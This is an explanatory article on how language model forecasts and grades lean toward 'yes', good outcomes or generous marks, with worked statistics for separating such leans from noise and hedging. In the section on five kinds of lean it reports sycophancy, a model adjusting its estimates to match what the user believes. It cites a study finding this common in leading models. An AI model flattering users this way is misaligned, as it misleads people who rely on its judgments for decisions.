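# Optimism and Pessimism Biases in Language Model Forecasts and Judgments

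## What does it mean for a model's judgments to lean one way?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and write text in reply to a request. People use them for writing and programming, and also to judge things such as how likely an event is, what mark an essay deserves, or how much a company will earn next year. Some errors in these judgments are scattered, too high in one case and too low in the next. A model's judgments lean one way when they are too high, or too low, on average over many cases. People commonly call such leans "optimism bias" or "pessimism bias", though they use both terms for several different things.

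In a 2024 forecasting tournament, Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, set 55 bots (programs that put questions to a language model and submit its answers) against ten professional forecasters. Its analysts took the median forecast of nine of the best bots on each of 113 questions and sorted these medians into five groups by size. In the group with forecasts of about 29%, the events happened 12% of the time. If the five groups were equal in size, about three of 23 events happened, while the forecasts implied six or seven. A gap in such a small group could be due to chance, but across all the groups together, the bots also expected events to happen more often than they did.

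Those bots are now old, and in spring 2026 a team of the ten best bots came so close to the professionals that Metaculus found no statistically significant difference between them. But an overall accuracy score doesn't show whether the remaining errors tend to go in the same direction.

### How a model gives a number

A model's probability is text that it writes on request. Metaculus has used nearly the same prompt for its own bots since 2024. The prompt describes the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview, then gives the question, some background, the exact conditions for a "yes", a news summary and the date. Before answering, the model must write how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one story that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". Its last line must be a probability between 0 and 100.

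The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. For a question about something that hasn't happened yet, this usually pushes the answer toward "no". So any lean in the answers reflects both the model and the prompt.

Other judgments work in much the same way. One numeric question on Metaculus was about the average US price of gasoline in April 2026 (the answer was $4.103 a gallon). To grade an essay, a model is given the essay and a marking scheme and asked for a mark. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, had models choose from a seven-point scale or from eleven steps between 0% and 100%. They let the model reason freely, then used a second prompt to extract the chosen option.

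The same prompt can produce different numbers on different runs, because models pick their words partly at random. Researchers reduce this noise by asking the same question repeatedly. In *OptimismBench*, a test for directional bias, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked a model each question five to ten times.

### Measuring the error and keeping its sign

A model's judgments have a lean, or directional bias, when their average signed error stays away from zero over many cases. The signed error of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 30% forecast therefore has an error of −0.70 if the event happens and +0.30 if it doesn't. A single error is little evidence of a lean, because a 30% forecast has to miss in one direction or the other. If a model gives 30% to each of ten events and three of them happen, the errors average zero.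 If only one happens, the average error is +0.20.

The base rate is the share of cases in which an event happens, or the share of a set of questions that resolve "yes". Axios (2025), using federal data, reported that 51.6% of new US businesses were still open after five years, so the base rate of five-year survival is 0.516. For any set of yes-or-no questions, the average signed error is the average forecast minus the base rate.

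Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about thirty of every hundred events forecast at 30% should happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better. A 30% forecast scores 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does.

Squaring a forecast's error removes its sign. A forecast of 70% for something that doesn't happen and a forecast of 30% for something that does both have a squared error of 0.49, although one was too high and the other too low. Cho and Koshiyama point out that the usual summaries of calibration have the same problem. They average the sizes of the gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, so an average gap of 5 points could come from a model that is always too optimistic, always too pessimistic, or neither.

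### A lean is not overconfidence

A forecaster can be overconfident without leaning toward "yes" or "no". Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to a hundred events, of which 75 happen, and 10% to another hundred, of which 25 happen. Every forecast is 15 points too extreme, but the average signed error is zero because the errors in the two groups cancel. Pulling all the forecasts toward the middle would correct this overconfidence, whereas correcting a lean requires a shift in one direction.

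Metaculus checked whether its professional forecasters were overconfident. In the top fifth of their forecasts, at around 83%, the event happened 72% of the time, which looks overconfident. In the bottom fifth, at around 2%, none of the events happened. If they had been overconfident at both ends, some of those unlikely events would have happened. Metaculus judged the professionals reasonably well calibrated.

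The bots' forecasts stayed closer to 50%, and far fewer were below 20%. This complicates the opening example, because events given a 29% chance will also happen less than 29% of the time if the forecaster is only hedging toward 50%. High forecasts help distinguish hedging from a lean toward "yes", since events that a hedger gives a 75% chance happen more than 75% of the time. The bots' five worst questions had forecasts between 70% and 75%, and all five resolved "no". But Metaculus selected those questions because the bots did worst on them, so they are weak evidence of a lean. Separating a lean from hedging requires a test on the whole set of questions.

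### Five leans that share a name

A founder asks a model whether her bakery will still be open in five years. Nothing about the bakery is unusual, so a sound answer is the base rate, about 52%. The invented answers below show five ways a model can be "too optimistic".

| Lean | Request | Sound answer | Answer with the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward "yes" (acquiescence) | Will it be open? Will it have closed? | 52% and 48% | 62% and 58% |
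| Toward good outcomes (outcome optimism) | The same two questions | 52% and 48% | 62% and 38% |
| Toward the user (sycophancy) | Will it be open? I'm sure it will. | 52% | 65% |
| Toward generous grades (leniency) | Mark my business plan out of ten. | 5 | 8 |
| Toward high returns | What would an investor earn per year? | 8% | 20% |

The top two rows are easy to confuse because the answer to "Will it be open?" is 62% in both. They differ only in the answer to the opposite question. A model that leans toward "yes" raises the probability of whatever the question asserts, including closure, so its two answers add up to 120%. A model that leans toward good outcomes can give consistent answers that add up to 100% and still overestimate the chance that a bakery stays open.

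The wording of the question also matters. Suppose the bakery has a 52% chance of staying open, and a model leans 10 points toward good outcomes and 10 points toward answering yes. If asked whether the bakery will stay open, the model answers 72%, because both leans raise its estimate. It gives the correct answer of 48% when asked whether the bakery will close, because the two leans then cancel.

Cho and Koshiyama built their benchmark on paired questions of this kind. Their score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, and they call a positive score optimistic. But a lean toward "yes" also produces a positive score. In their opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of succeeding and a 15% chance of failing. The answers add up to 85, so the formula gives −15 and counts the pair as pessimistic, even though the forecast sounds optimistic.

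The same pairs show that training can change these numbers a lot. A base model only continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. For Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the two answers added up to about 116 on average before post-training and about 100 after. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the average total rose from about 94 to about 119.

A sycophantic model's answer depends on who is asking. If the founder's business partner wants to get out and writes that the bakery is obviously doomed, the model lowers its estimate from 52% and looks pessimistic, even though the evidence about the bakery is the same in both conversations. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers were common across the leading public models.

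No later event can prove a grade of 8 out of 10 wrong, so the only way to check it is against a better judge or a clearer standard. An expected return depends on both how many businesses survive and how much the successful ones earn, so a model could underestimate the bakery's chance of survival and overestimate the investor's return in the same reply.

The right answer to a question about business survival depends on the place and period it covers. Five-year survival ranges from 41.1% in Washington state to 57.6% in West Virginia, according to Axios. The national ten-year rate is much lower, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024) shows. A model that answers 52% to a question about ten-year survival may have used the wrong base rate rather than shown a bias toward optimism.

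### Optimism in people

The idea of an optimism bias comes from psychology. The Affective Brain Lab's *Prediction and Optimism* describes it as people's tendency to overestimate the chance of good future outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. Psychologists have measured something narrower than this.

Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students how their own chances of 42 events compared with their classmates' chances. Overall, the students rated their chances as above average for good events and below average for bad ones. Any one student could be right, but across the whole group these differences should average out to zero, so a consistent lean in one direction looks like bias.

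That argument has a flaw, which Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) explain in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* with the example of a disease that 6% of people get. People rate their own risk on the usual scale, from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). If everybody knew their own future, the 94% who would stay healthy would circle −1, and the 6% who would fall ill would circle +3. The average would be −0.76, which researchers would read as optimism, although nobody had made a mistake. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for such effects and found no remaining optimism.

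In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) measured how people revise their beliefs. Nineteen participants estimated their own chance of experiencing 80 bad events, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. They saw the average chance for people like them and later estimated again. In the paper's illustration, someone who estimates a 40% chance of cancer and then sees an average of 30% lowers their estimate to 31%, while someone who estimates 10% and sees the same average raises theirs only to 14%. Fifteen of the nineteen participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news.

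Shah and colleagues disputed this finding, reporting that the pattern reverses for good events, with people changing their beliefs more after bad news. *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, a reply to them, attributes the reversal to two methodological flaws and reports optimistic updating for both good and bad events.

Both experiments were about a person's own future. A model estimating whether a stranger's bakery will survive has no stake in the outcome, so a high estimate isn't the same phenomenon, and explanations based on human hopes and fears don't necessarily apply. The warning from Harris and colleagues applies better. Rare events and a scale with fixed ends can skew estimates even without a preference for good outcomes.

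### Why the direction matters

Averaging removes noise and leaves a lean where it was. Suppose each answer differs from the right probability by a fixed lean $b$ plus independent noise with standard deviation $s$. The expected squared error of the average of $n$ answers is then

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

With a lean of 10 points and noise of 15 points, a single answer typically misses by about 18 points and the average of nine answers by about 11. The average of a million answers would still miss by about 10. The 29% in the opening example was the median of nine bots' forecasts, and it was still 17 points above what happened.

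Combining forecasts from different models helps only if their errors differ. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 prediction-market questions, and defined a crowd's diversity as weak correlation between errors rather than spread among estimates. For example, nine forecasts spread between 40% and 70% are all too high if the right answer is 30%, and so is their average.

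When a model's forecasts lean one way, so do the decisions based on them. Suppose a lender approves any business with at least a 60% chance of lasting five years, but relies on a model whose estimates are always 10 points too high. The lender will then approve every business whose true chance is at least 50%. Random errors of the same size would lead the lender to accept some weak applicants and reject some strong ones, but this lender makes only the first mistake, and makes it across the whole loan book. If the estimates were always 10 points too low, the lender would instead reject sound businesses whose true chance is between 60% and 70%. That harm is harder to see because nobody finds out how those businesses would have done with the loan.

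A model's lean may also spread to the people who use it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which interacting with biased AI systems made people's own judgments more biased, and significantly more so than interacting with other people did. The experiments tested perceptual, emotional and social judgments but not forecasts or grades, though it's reasonable to guess that those would work similarly.

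## How can a lean be told apart from noise, hedging and the choice of questions?

Suppose a model's forecasts average 40% on a set of questions of which 30% resolve "yes". The average signed error of +10 points could come from a lean toward "yes", from hedging toward 50% when most of the questions resolve "no", or, if the set is small, from chance. Distinguishing between these explanations takes some algebra and usually extra data, such as repeated answers, reversed questions or a longer record of outcomes.

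### Noise in repeated answers

Put one question to a model many times. Let $p$ be any one of its answers, $m$ the average of all the answers, and $y$ the outcome, 1 or 0. The error of a single answer has two parts:

$$p - y = (m - y) + (p - m).$$

The part $m - y$ is the same on every run. The part $p - m$ changes from run to run and averages zero. Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term, $2(m-y)(p-m)$, which also averages zero because $m - y$ never changes. So the expected squared error is

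$$E\left[(p-y)^2\right] = (m-y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

Averaging $k$ independent answers divides the variance by $k$ but does not change $(m-y)^2$, just as it did not change a fixed lean in the previous section.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of noise from published scores. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B each of 965 questions about news events five times. Before any extra training, its single answers had a Brier score of 0.186, and the median of five scored 0.179. If the median removes about as much noise as an average would (four fifths of the variance), the answers to one question had a standard deviation of nine or ten percentage points. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) averaged ten runs of a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search. This cut its Brier score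 of 0.152 by 6.6%, which implies a standard deviation of ten or eleven points. In both cases noise made up only about 5% to 7% of the squared error.

Averaging also leaves most of the calibration error (the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies). Taking the median of five answers lowered GPT-OSS-120B's error from 0.110 to 0.107. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), averaging three answers from Claude Sonnet 4 lowered it from 0.104 to 0.100, while a formula fitted to outcomes lowered it to 0.034. For Llama-3.3-70B, averaging ten answers lowered it from 0.119 to 0.099, and the formula lowered it to 0.051. Most of the miscalibration was therefore the same on every run. This doesn't establish a lean, because calibration error doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low, and hedging and overconfidence also repeat from run to run.

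Noise can also shift the average answer in one direction near the ends of the scale. Suppose the right answer is 5% and the model's estimate is 15 points too high half the time and 15 points too low the other half. It can't answer −10%, so it answers 0% or 20%, and the average is 10%. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, give this as one reason averages of many people's forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. They also point out that people overestimate rare events and underestimate nearly certain ones, and that forecasters who know they have little information stay close to their starting estimates.

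### What the Brier score mixes together

The same algebra works across questions. If $e_i$ is the signed error on question $i$ and $\bar e$ is the average over $n$ questions, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum e_i^2 = \bar e^{\,2} + \frac{1}{n}\sum (e_i - \bar e)^2.$$

The left side is the Brier score. On the right, $\bar e$ is the average signed error, and the other term is the spread of the errors around it.

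Much of that spread would remain even if every forecast matched the event's true probability. If an event has a true probability of 30% and a forecaster says exactly 30%, the expected squared error is still 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because the event either happens or doesn't. A lean of 10 points adds only 0.01. A lean big enough to change a lending decision could therefore account for the whole difference between Brier scores of 0.15 and 0.16, which look almost equally good.

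The spread of a model's forecasts across different questions should not be treated as noise, because it also reflects what the model knows. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) show in *Partial Information Framework* that calibrated forecasts average to the base rate, whatever the forecaster knows, and that their variance grows as the forecaster learns more. Someone who knows nothing about 100 elections gives the same forecast for all of them, while a better-informed forecaster says 5% for some and 95% for others. Only variation unrelated to the outcomes is noise, which is why repeated answers to a fixed question are so useful for measuring it.

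### Hedging on a lopsided set of questions

Take 100 questions. The true probability is 10% for 75 of them and 90% for the other 25, so the base rate is 30%. A hedger knows all this but halves every distance from 50%, saying 30% instead of 10% and 70% instead of 90%. The hedger's forecasts average

$$0.75 \times 30\% + 0.25 \times 70\% = 40\%.$$

The average error is the same +10 points as in the opening, even though this forecaster has no preference for "yes". It is positive because the 75 unlikely events that raise it outnumber the 25 likely events that lower it.

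If a forecaster hedges by moving unbiased forecasts halfway toward 50%, their average signed error on questions with base rate $r$ is $(50\% - r)/2$. This error is zero when the base rate is 50% and positive when the base rate is lower. Sets of forecasting questions often have a base rate well below 50%. In Turtel and colleagues' test set it was 28.5%, so this forecaster would have seemed to overpredict "yes" by almost 11 points.

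Reversing the questions helps distinguish a hedger from a forecaster with a real lean toward "yes". For example, "Will the bill pass?" becomes "Will the bill fail to pass?" After the reversal, 75 of the 100 questions have a true probability of 90%, and the base rate is 70%. The hedger's forecasts average 60%, an error of −10 points, whereas the forecaster with a real lean toward "yes" is too high in both versions. The table compares four invented forecasters on these 100 questions. Those with a lean multiply the odds of the event they favour by 2.5, which avoids answers above 100%. The last two columns come from the recalibration formula below.

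| Forecaster | Answer when truth is 10% | Answer when truth is 90% | Average error | Average error, reversed | Intercept $a$ | Slope $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges toward 50% | 30% | 70% | +10 | −10 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Is overconfident | 1% | 99% | −4 | +4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leans toward "yes" | 22% | 96% | +10 | +7 | −0.9 | 1 |
| Leans toward good outcomes ("yes" is good) | 22% | 96% | +10 | −10 | −0.9 | 1 |

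Reversing the questions is not enough on its own to separate outcome optimism from hedging. If "yes" was the good outcome in the original questions, it is the bad one in the reversed questions, so the error from optimism changes sign, just as the error from hedging does. Overconfidence on a set of mostly unlikely events also looks like a mild lean toward "no". Both problems require checking how the error changes with the size of the forecast.

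### Reading the intercept and the slope

Log-odds are the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. They are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. Logistic recalibration, which machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling, fits a straight line on this scale:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $p$ is the model's forecast and $q$ is the corrected probability. The researcher chooses $a$ and $b$ so that the corrected probabilities fit the known outcomes as well as possible.

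The slope $b$ multiplies the log-odds of each forecast, which moves forecasts away from 50% or toward it. The hedger's 70% has log-odds of 0.85 and the true 90% has 2.20, so $b$ has to be about 2.6. A slope below 1 means the forecasts were too extreme. The intercept $a$ moves every forecast in the same direction. A lean toward "yes" makes $a$ negative because the correction has to lower the forecasts.

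For the forecaster who favours good outcomes, the intercept is −0.9 on the original questions and +0.9 on the reversed ones. For the forecaster who leans toward "yes", it is −0.9 on both versions, and for the hedger it is zero on both. Fitting the line to both versions therefore distinguishes all four rows of the table, as long as "yes" is always the good outcome in one version. If a question set mixes good and bad events, optimism can raise some answers and lower others, leaving the intercept near zero.

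The intercept alone can mislead, though, because forecasters don't always hedge toward 50%. Suppose someone knows that the base rate in the example is 30% and moves each forecast halfway toward it on the log-odds scale, forecasting about 18% when the true probability is 10% and about 66% when it is 90%. These forecasts average 30%, so the average signed error is zero. But the fitted line has a slope of 2 and an intercept of +0.85, and a reader who looked only at the intercept would wrongly infer a lean toward "no".

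It helps to find the forecast that the correction leaves unchanged, which has log-odds of $a/(1-b)$. It is 50% for the hedger in the table and 30% for this forecaster. If it were 70%, the forecaster would be hedging toward too high a number, which on a balanced set of questions would be a lean toward "yes". If the slope is 1 and the intercept is not zero, the correction moves every forecast in the same direction.

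Peker and Wilkening show that a correction can move a forecast the wrong way if it assumes the wrong centre. A group starts from a shared belief of 70%, and each person then sees some private evidence. If the evidence points toward "no", their average forecast might fall to 60%. Pushing 60% away from 50% moves it up, against the evidence. They instead estimate the shared starting point by asking people what they think others will say, and push the average away from that.

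Published results differ on whether pushing language models' forecasts toward 0 and 1 makes them more accurate. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), it did, as we would expect if the system was hedging. But when Yuan and colleagues did this to their GPT-5.1 forecaster by multiplying its log-odds by a fixed √3, its Brier score got 1.7% worse, so a correction that helps one system can evidently go too far on another.

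Calibration also depends on the prompt. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. But when the prompt asked for the forecast as a story, two Claude Sonnet models gave probabilities of about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. Correcting one model family's forecasts can therefore require a slope below 1 under one prompt and above 1 under another.

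Telling a lean from hedging requires forecasts on questions that resolved "no" as well as questions that resolved "yes". *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models' forecasts with prices on prediction markets, where traders bet on events, and found that most models gave lower probabilities than the markets did, which it describes as conservatism. But the comparison covered only markets that resolved "yes", where a model that hedges by keeping its forecasts near 50% and a model that leans toward "no" would both be too low. Comparing forecasts on markets that resolved "no" would separate the two, because the hedging model would be too high there.

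A single line can also hide differences between kinds of question. If a model leans upward on politics and downward on economics, the pooled intercept may be close to zero, and a different mix of questions would change it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) deals with this by giving each of nine question sources its own offset, added to a shared intercept and slope. It reports that its model was overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a source of economic data. Separate offsets are well suited to a lean that varies by source, but they do less for overconfidence that varies by source because all the sources share one slope.

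### Asking about an event and its opposite

Reversed questions are useful even before anyone knows the outcome. Let $p$ now be the true chance of success in percentage points, $c$ the model's acquiescence and $v$ its outcome optimism, both also in points. Acquiescence raises both answers. Outcome optimism raises the answer about success and lowers the answer about failure:

$$s_+ = p + c + v$$

$$s_- = (100 - p) + c - v.$$

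Adding the two answers and subtracting 100 leaves

$$s_+ + s_- - 100 = 2c.$$

Both $p$ and $v$ cancel, so under these equations the sum that Cho and Koshiyama use as an optimism score measures only acquiescence.

For the bakery from the previous section, the model with both leans answered 72% and 48%. These add up to 120, so $2c$ is 20 and $c$ is 10. With no optimism, the answers would have been 62% and 58%, which also add up to 120.

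The pair does contain some information about optimism. Converting the second answer into a chance of success and averaging it with the first gives the midpoint

$$\frac{s_+ + (100 - s_-)}{2} = p + v.$$

For the bakery, the midpoint is (72 + 52)/2 = 62. If the true chance $p$ is 52%, optimism accounts for the other 10 points. But if nobody knows $p$, the 62 could equally come from an unbiased model judging an unusually good bakery.

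A researcher who doesn't know $p$ can change how desirable the event is while leaving its probability alone. For example, the researcher can give a model the same description of the sky and the same forecast twice, and ask each time for the chance of rain. In the first version, rain would spoil someone's outdoor wedding, and in the second, it would let someone test a rain gauge. The midpoints are then $p - v$ and $p + v$, and half the difference is $v$. The main difficulty is keeping the story from giving information about the event. A farmer desperate for rain would be a poor choice, because the desperation suggests a dry spell.

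Hedging toward 50% doesn't change the sum of the probabilities given to an event and its opposite. A forecaster who hedges by saying 30% for an event will say 70% for its opposite, and the total is still 100%. Hedging does pull the midpoint toward 50%, so optimism is easiest to measure on events whose true probability is close to 50%, where hedging has little effect.

These equations assume that acquiescence is equally strong in both questions. If it adds $c_+$ to the answer about success and $c_-$ to the answer about failure, the sum of the answers reveals only the total, $c_+ + c_-$, and $(c_+ - c_-)/2$ is added to the midpoint, where it looks like optimism. The two events must also be exact opposites. Sound answers about "makes a profit" and "makes a loss" can add up to less than 100 because the pair leaves out breaking even.

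Noise affects pairs as well. Yuan and colleagues asked their GPT-5.1 forecaster about events and their complements, and the two forecasts missed a total of 100% by about 22 points (the square root of the average squared gap). Squaring removed the sign, so the totals could have been too high, as acquiescence would make them, too low, or a mixture. If each answer scatters by ten or eleven points, as their averaging result suggests, noise alone scatters the total by about 15 points, which accounts for almost half of the squared gap. Measuring a lean requires averaging the signed gaps over many pairs, preferably with several runs of each.

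### The bias-information-noise model

The methods described so far need repeated answers or reversed questions. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) instead compares two groups of forecasters, such as trained and untrained people, and estimates how much bias, information and noise each contribute to the difference in accuracy. It uses the groups' probability forecasts for many yes-or-no events and the outcomes of those events. The groups can differ in size, and different people can answer different questions.

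They explain information, noise and bias with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Without more information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts vary with the outcome, so their variation is information. If the forecaster sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one, the forecasts are still 50% half the time and 0% the other half, but the variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome. Both forecasters average 25%. A third forecaster sees the real first toss but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and so says 60% or 0%. The average is 30%, and the extra five points are bias.

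To apply this to real events, the model imagines that all the clues bearing on an event add up to a hidden total $Z^*$, and that the event happens if the total is above zero. The total has a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean $\mu^*$ that fits the base rate. Each forecaster has an impression $Z$ of that total, where

$$\text{bias: } \mu = E[Z] - E[Z^*]$$

$$\text{information: } \gamma = \mathrm{Cov}(Z, Z^*)$$

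$$\text{noise: } \delta = \mathrm{Var}(Z) - \mathrm{Cov}(Z, Z^*).$$

Information, $\gamma$, runs from 0, for someone who knows nothing beyond the base rate, to 1, for someone who could foresee every outcome. Noise can't be negative. The forecaster turns the impression, $Z$, into a probability with the formula $\Phi\left(Z/\sqrt{1-\gamma}\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On a probability scale, a large bias pushes forecasts toward 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for noise. An unbounded hidden scale avoids this problem.

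Satopää and colleagues formally assume that the hidden quantities follow normal distributions, that forecasters within a group are interchangeable, and that events are independent, with the same base rate and the same expected bias, information and noise. Their method also requires forecasters to be unaware of their own bias and noise, because forecasts from people who had already corrected for both would no longer show them.

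The model was tested on a US intelligence forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Every question was recoded so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened in about 19% of cases. A positive bias therefore means expecting too much change, however the question was originally worded. Most groups had a positive bias, estimated at 0.46 for untrained individuals on a scale where zero is unbiased.

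That number can be converted to an average signed error using the model's formulas, which imply an average forecast of $\Phi\left((\mu^*+\mu)/\sqrt{1+\delta}\right)$. With the estimates for untrained individuals, this comes to about 38%, twice the true rate of change. Setting the bias to zero and keeping the noise gives about 26%. Under the model, then, bias accounts for about 12 of the 19 points by which these people overpredicted change, and noise accounts for the other seven. Noise pushes the average toward 50% here for much the same reason as it does near the ends of the probability scale.

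The effect of removing bias on the Brier score depends on how much noise remains. To split the score, Satopää and colleagues therefore change the three components one at a time, in all six possible orders, and average the results. By this method, removing all noise would have cut the control groups' error by roughly half, and removing all bias would have cut it by roughly a quarter. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues later applied the split to methods of combining forecasts in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. They found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, as the algebra for repeated answers predicts.

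The model used by Satopää and colleagues can't represent a forecaster who is simply too cautious, which is a problem for studying leans. They count both overconfidence and underconfidence as noise, but in the model more noise makes forecasts too extreme. Forecasts with no bias and no noise are already calibrated, and noise can't go below zero. On questions that mostly resolve "no", a forecaster who only hedges would therefore probably come out as poorly informed and biased upward, which is the confusion described in the worked example. So it makes sense to check the recalibration slope before trusting the bias estimate.

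Turtel and colleagues applied the model to GPT-OSS-120B and to versions trained with different scoring rules, treating each version's five answers per question as a group of forecasters. It is easy to defend treating these answers as interchangeable, because all five come from one model and one prompt. But the comparison uses the absolute size of the bias, so the finding that one version had less bias than another does not show whether the bias was upward or downward.

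### How many questions are enough?

The average signed error has a standard error of

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of the errors}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of independent questions. With a Brier score around 0.19, the errors have a standard deviation of about 43 points, so 100 questions give a 95% interval of about 8.5 points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 5 points takes nearly 300 questions, and narrowing it to 2 points takes about 1,800. If the Metaculus bots of 2024 had a similar spread of errors, the tournament's 113 questions could pin down their lean only to within about 8 points.

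Collecting more answers to the same questions hardly reduces uncertainty, because most of the spread comes from the events. Turtel and colleagues had 4,825 forecasts but only 965 outcomes, and taking the median of five answers per question would narrow the interval by only about 2%. They correctly estimated uncertainty by drawing whole questions at random, with all five answers attached, instead of treating each answer as separate evidence.

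In the intelligence tournament, too, the precision of a bias estimate depended on the number of questions rather than the number of forecasters. Satopää and colleagues estimated the bias of untrained individuals in several comparisons. The 95% interval was 0.29 to 0.65 with 191 questions and widened to 0.23 to 0.81 with 87, even though the typical question in the smaller set had more untrained forecasters (116 against 75).

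Paired questions can give a precise estimate with far fewer questions because the calculation doesn't use outcomes. With 60 pairs, Cho and Koshiyama's intervals extend only about two or three points either side of a model's average. These intervals describe how consistent a model's answers are with each other, but they don't measure how well those answers match real outcomes.

### Questions that share an outcome

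All of these intervals assume independent questions, and forecasting questions often come in families. Yuan and colleagues give the example of two questions about one election, whether a candidate wins by at least 1% and whether the same candidate wins by at least 5%. A landslide makes both forecasts too low at once. If questions come in groups of $m$, and the errors within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error grows by a factor of

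$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

For 100 questions in ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the factor is 5.5. The 100 questions then provide about as much evidence as 18 independent ones, and the interval widens from 8.5 points either side to about 20.

Yuan and colleagues built their test set of 1,344 questions from datasets such as economic statistics and share prices, and many of the questions ask about the same quantity on several dates. Treating all the questions as independent would make an average error look more certain than it is.

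Related questions can also make recalibration look more effective than it is. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tests its correction by leaving out one forecast at a time and fitting the line to the rest. The paper warns that the rest can include forecasts for the same question on other dates, so the results may be too favourable and don't establish how well the correction would work on new questions. Leaving out all versions of a question together avoids this problem, as does resampling whole families of related questions when estimating an interval.

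Some sets of questions are less affected by dependence between events. The intelligence tournament covered topics as different as bond yields, Arctic sea ice and Ebola. Satopää and colleagues checked more than 1,200 pairs of events in each experimental condition and found an average correlation of 0.12 between the forecasts for paired events. In simulations, dependence of that size did little harm to their estimates. They caution that macroeconomic questions may be far more dependent, since many of them reflect one underlying process.

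Grouping questions by topic doesn't help if a single shock hits all the topics. Suppose a model forecasts the share prices of 200 companies over the same three months, and the whole market falls. Most of its forecasts will be too high, and a confidence interval for the average error based on 200 questions will be narrow and well away from zero, even though the errors come mostly from one surprise. To distinguish a lean from this kind of bad luck, researchers need forecasts from many periods, including some in which the market rose.

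## Do models predict "yes" too often in forecasting tournaments?

In a live forecasting tournament, nobody knows the answers yet, so a model can't have read them during training. Most of the questions resolve "no". Metaculus says about 70% of questions on its main site do, and 80% of the yes-or-no questions in its bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025 did. As the previous section showed, hedging toward 50% on questions like these also makes forecasts too high on average, so an average that is too high doesn't by itself establish a lean toward "yes".

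### The first tests

In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered OpenAI's GPT-4 in a three-month Metaculus tournament that began in July 2023. They scored it on 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the moon. GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20, against 0.07 for the median human forecast. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, but GPT-4's advantage over that baseline was not statistically significant with so few questions.

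Schoenegger and Park suggested that training on human feedback might have made GPT-4 cautious, pulling its forecasts toward 50%. Its forecasts varied less than the crowd's, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points compared with 29, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Calculated from the paper's measures of spread, GPT-4's average forecast was about 44% and the crowd's was about 39%. Hedging toward 50% could explain that gap, as could a tendency to lean toward "yes".

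The next tournament gave clearer evidence of a lean toward "yes". *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) put 31 questions to twelve models, ranging from the small Mistral-7B to GPT-4, three times each. The questions included whether Hamas would lose control of Gaza and whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000. The 1,007 forecasts averaged 57.35%, about 12 points above the 45% of questions (14 of 31) that resolved "yes". The paper calls this an acquiescence effect.

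Hedging toward 50% can't explain this result by itself. If the true probabilities averaged 45%, hedging could raise the average forecast to 50% at most. But the 12-point gap could be due to chance. The paper tests whether the average forecast differs from 50%, treating all 1,007 forecasts as independent. (The reported test statistic, 86.20, fits a comparison with 0%; against 50% it would be about 11.) This test doesn't account for chance in how the 31 questions turned out. With Brier scores of around 0.2, the average error over 31 questions is uncertain by about 16 points either way.

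The median of all the models' forecasts scored 0.20, close to the human crowd's 0.19, and Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that taking the median counteracts the acquiescence. But a median removes noise, not a bias the models share, and in the paper's own calibration analysis the combined forecast still overpredicted events.

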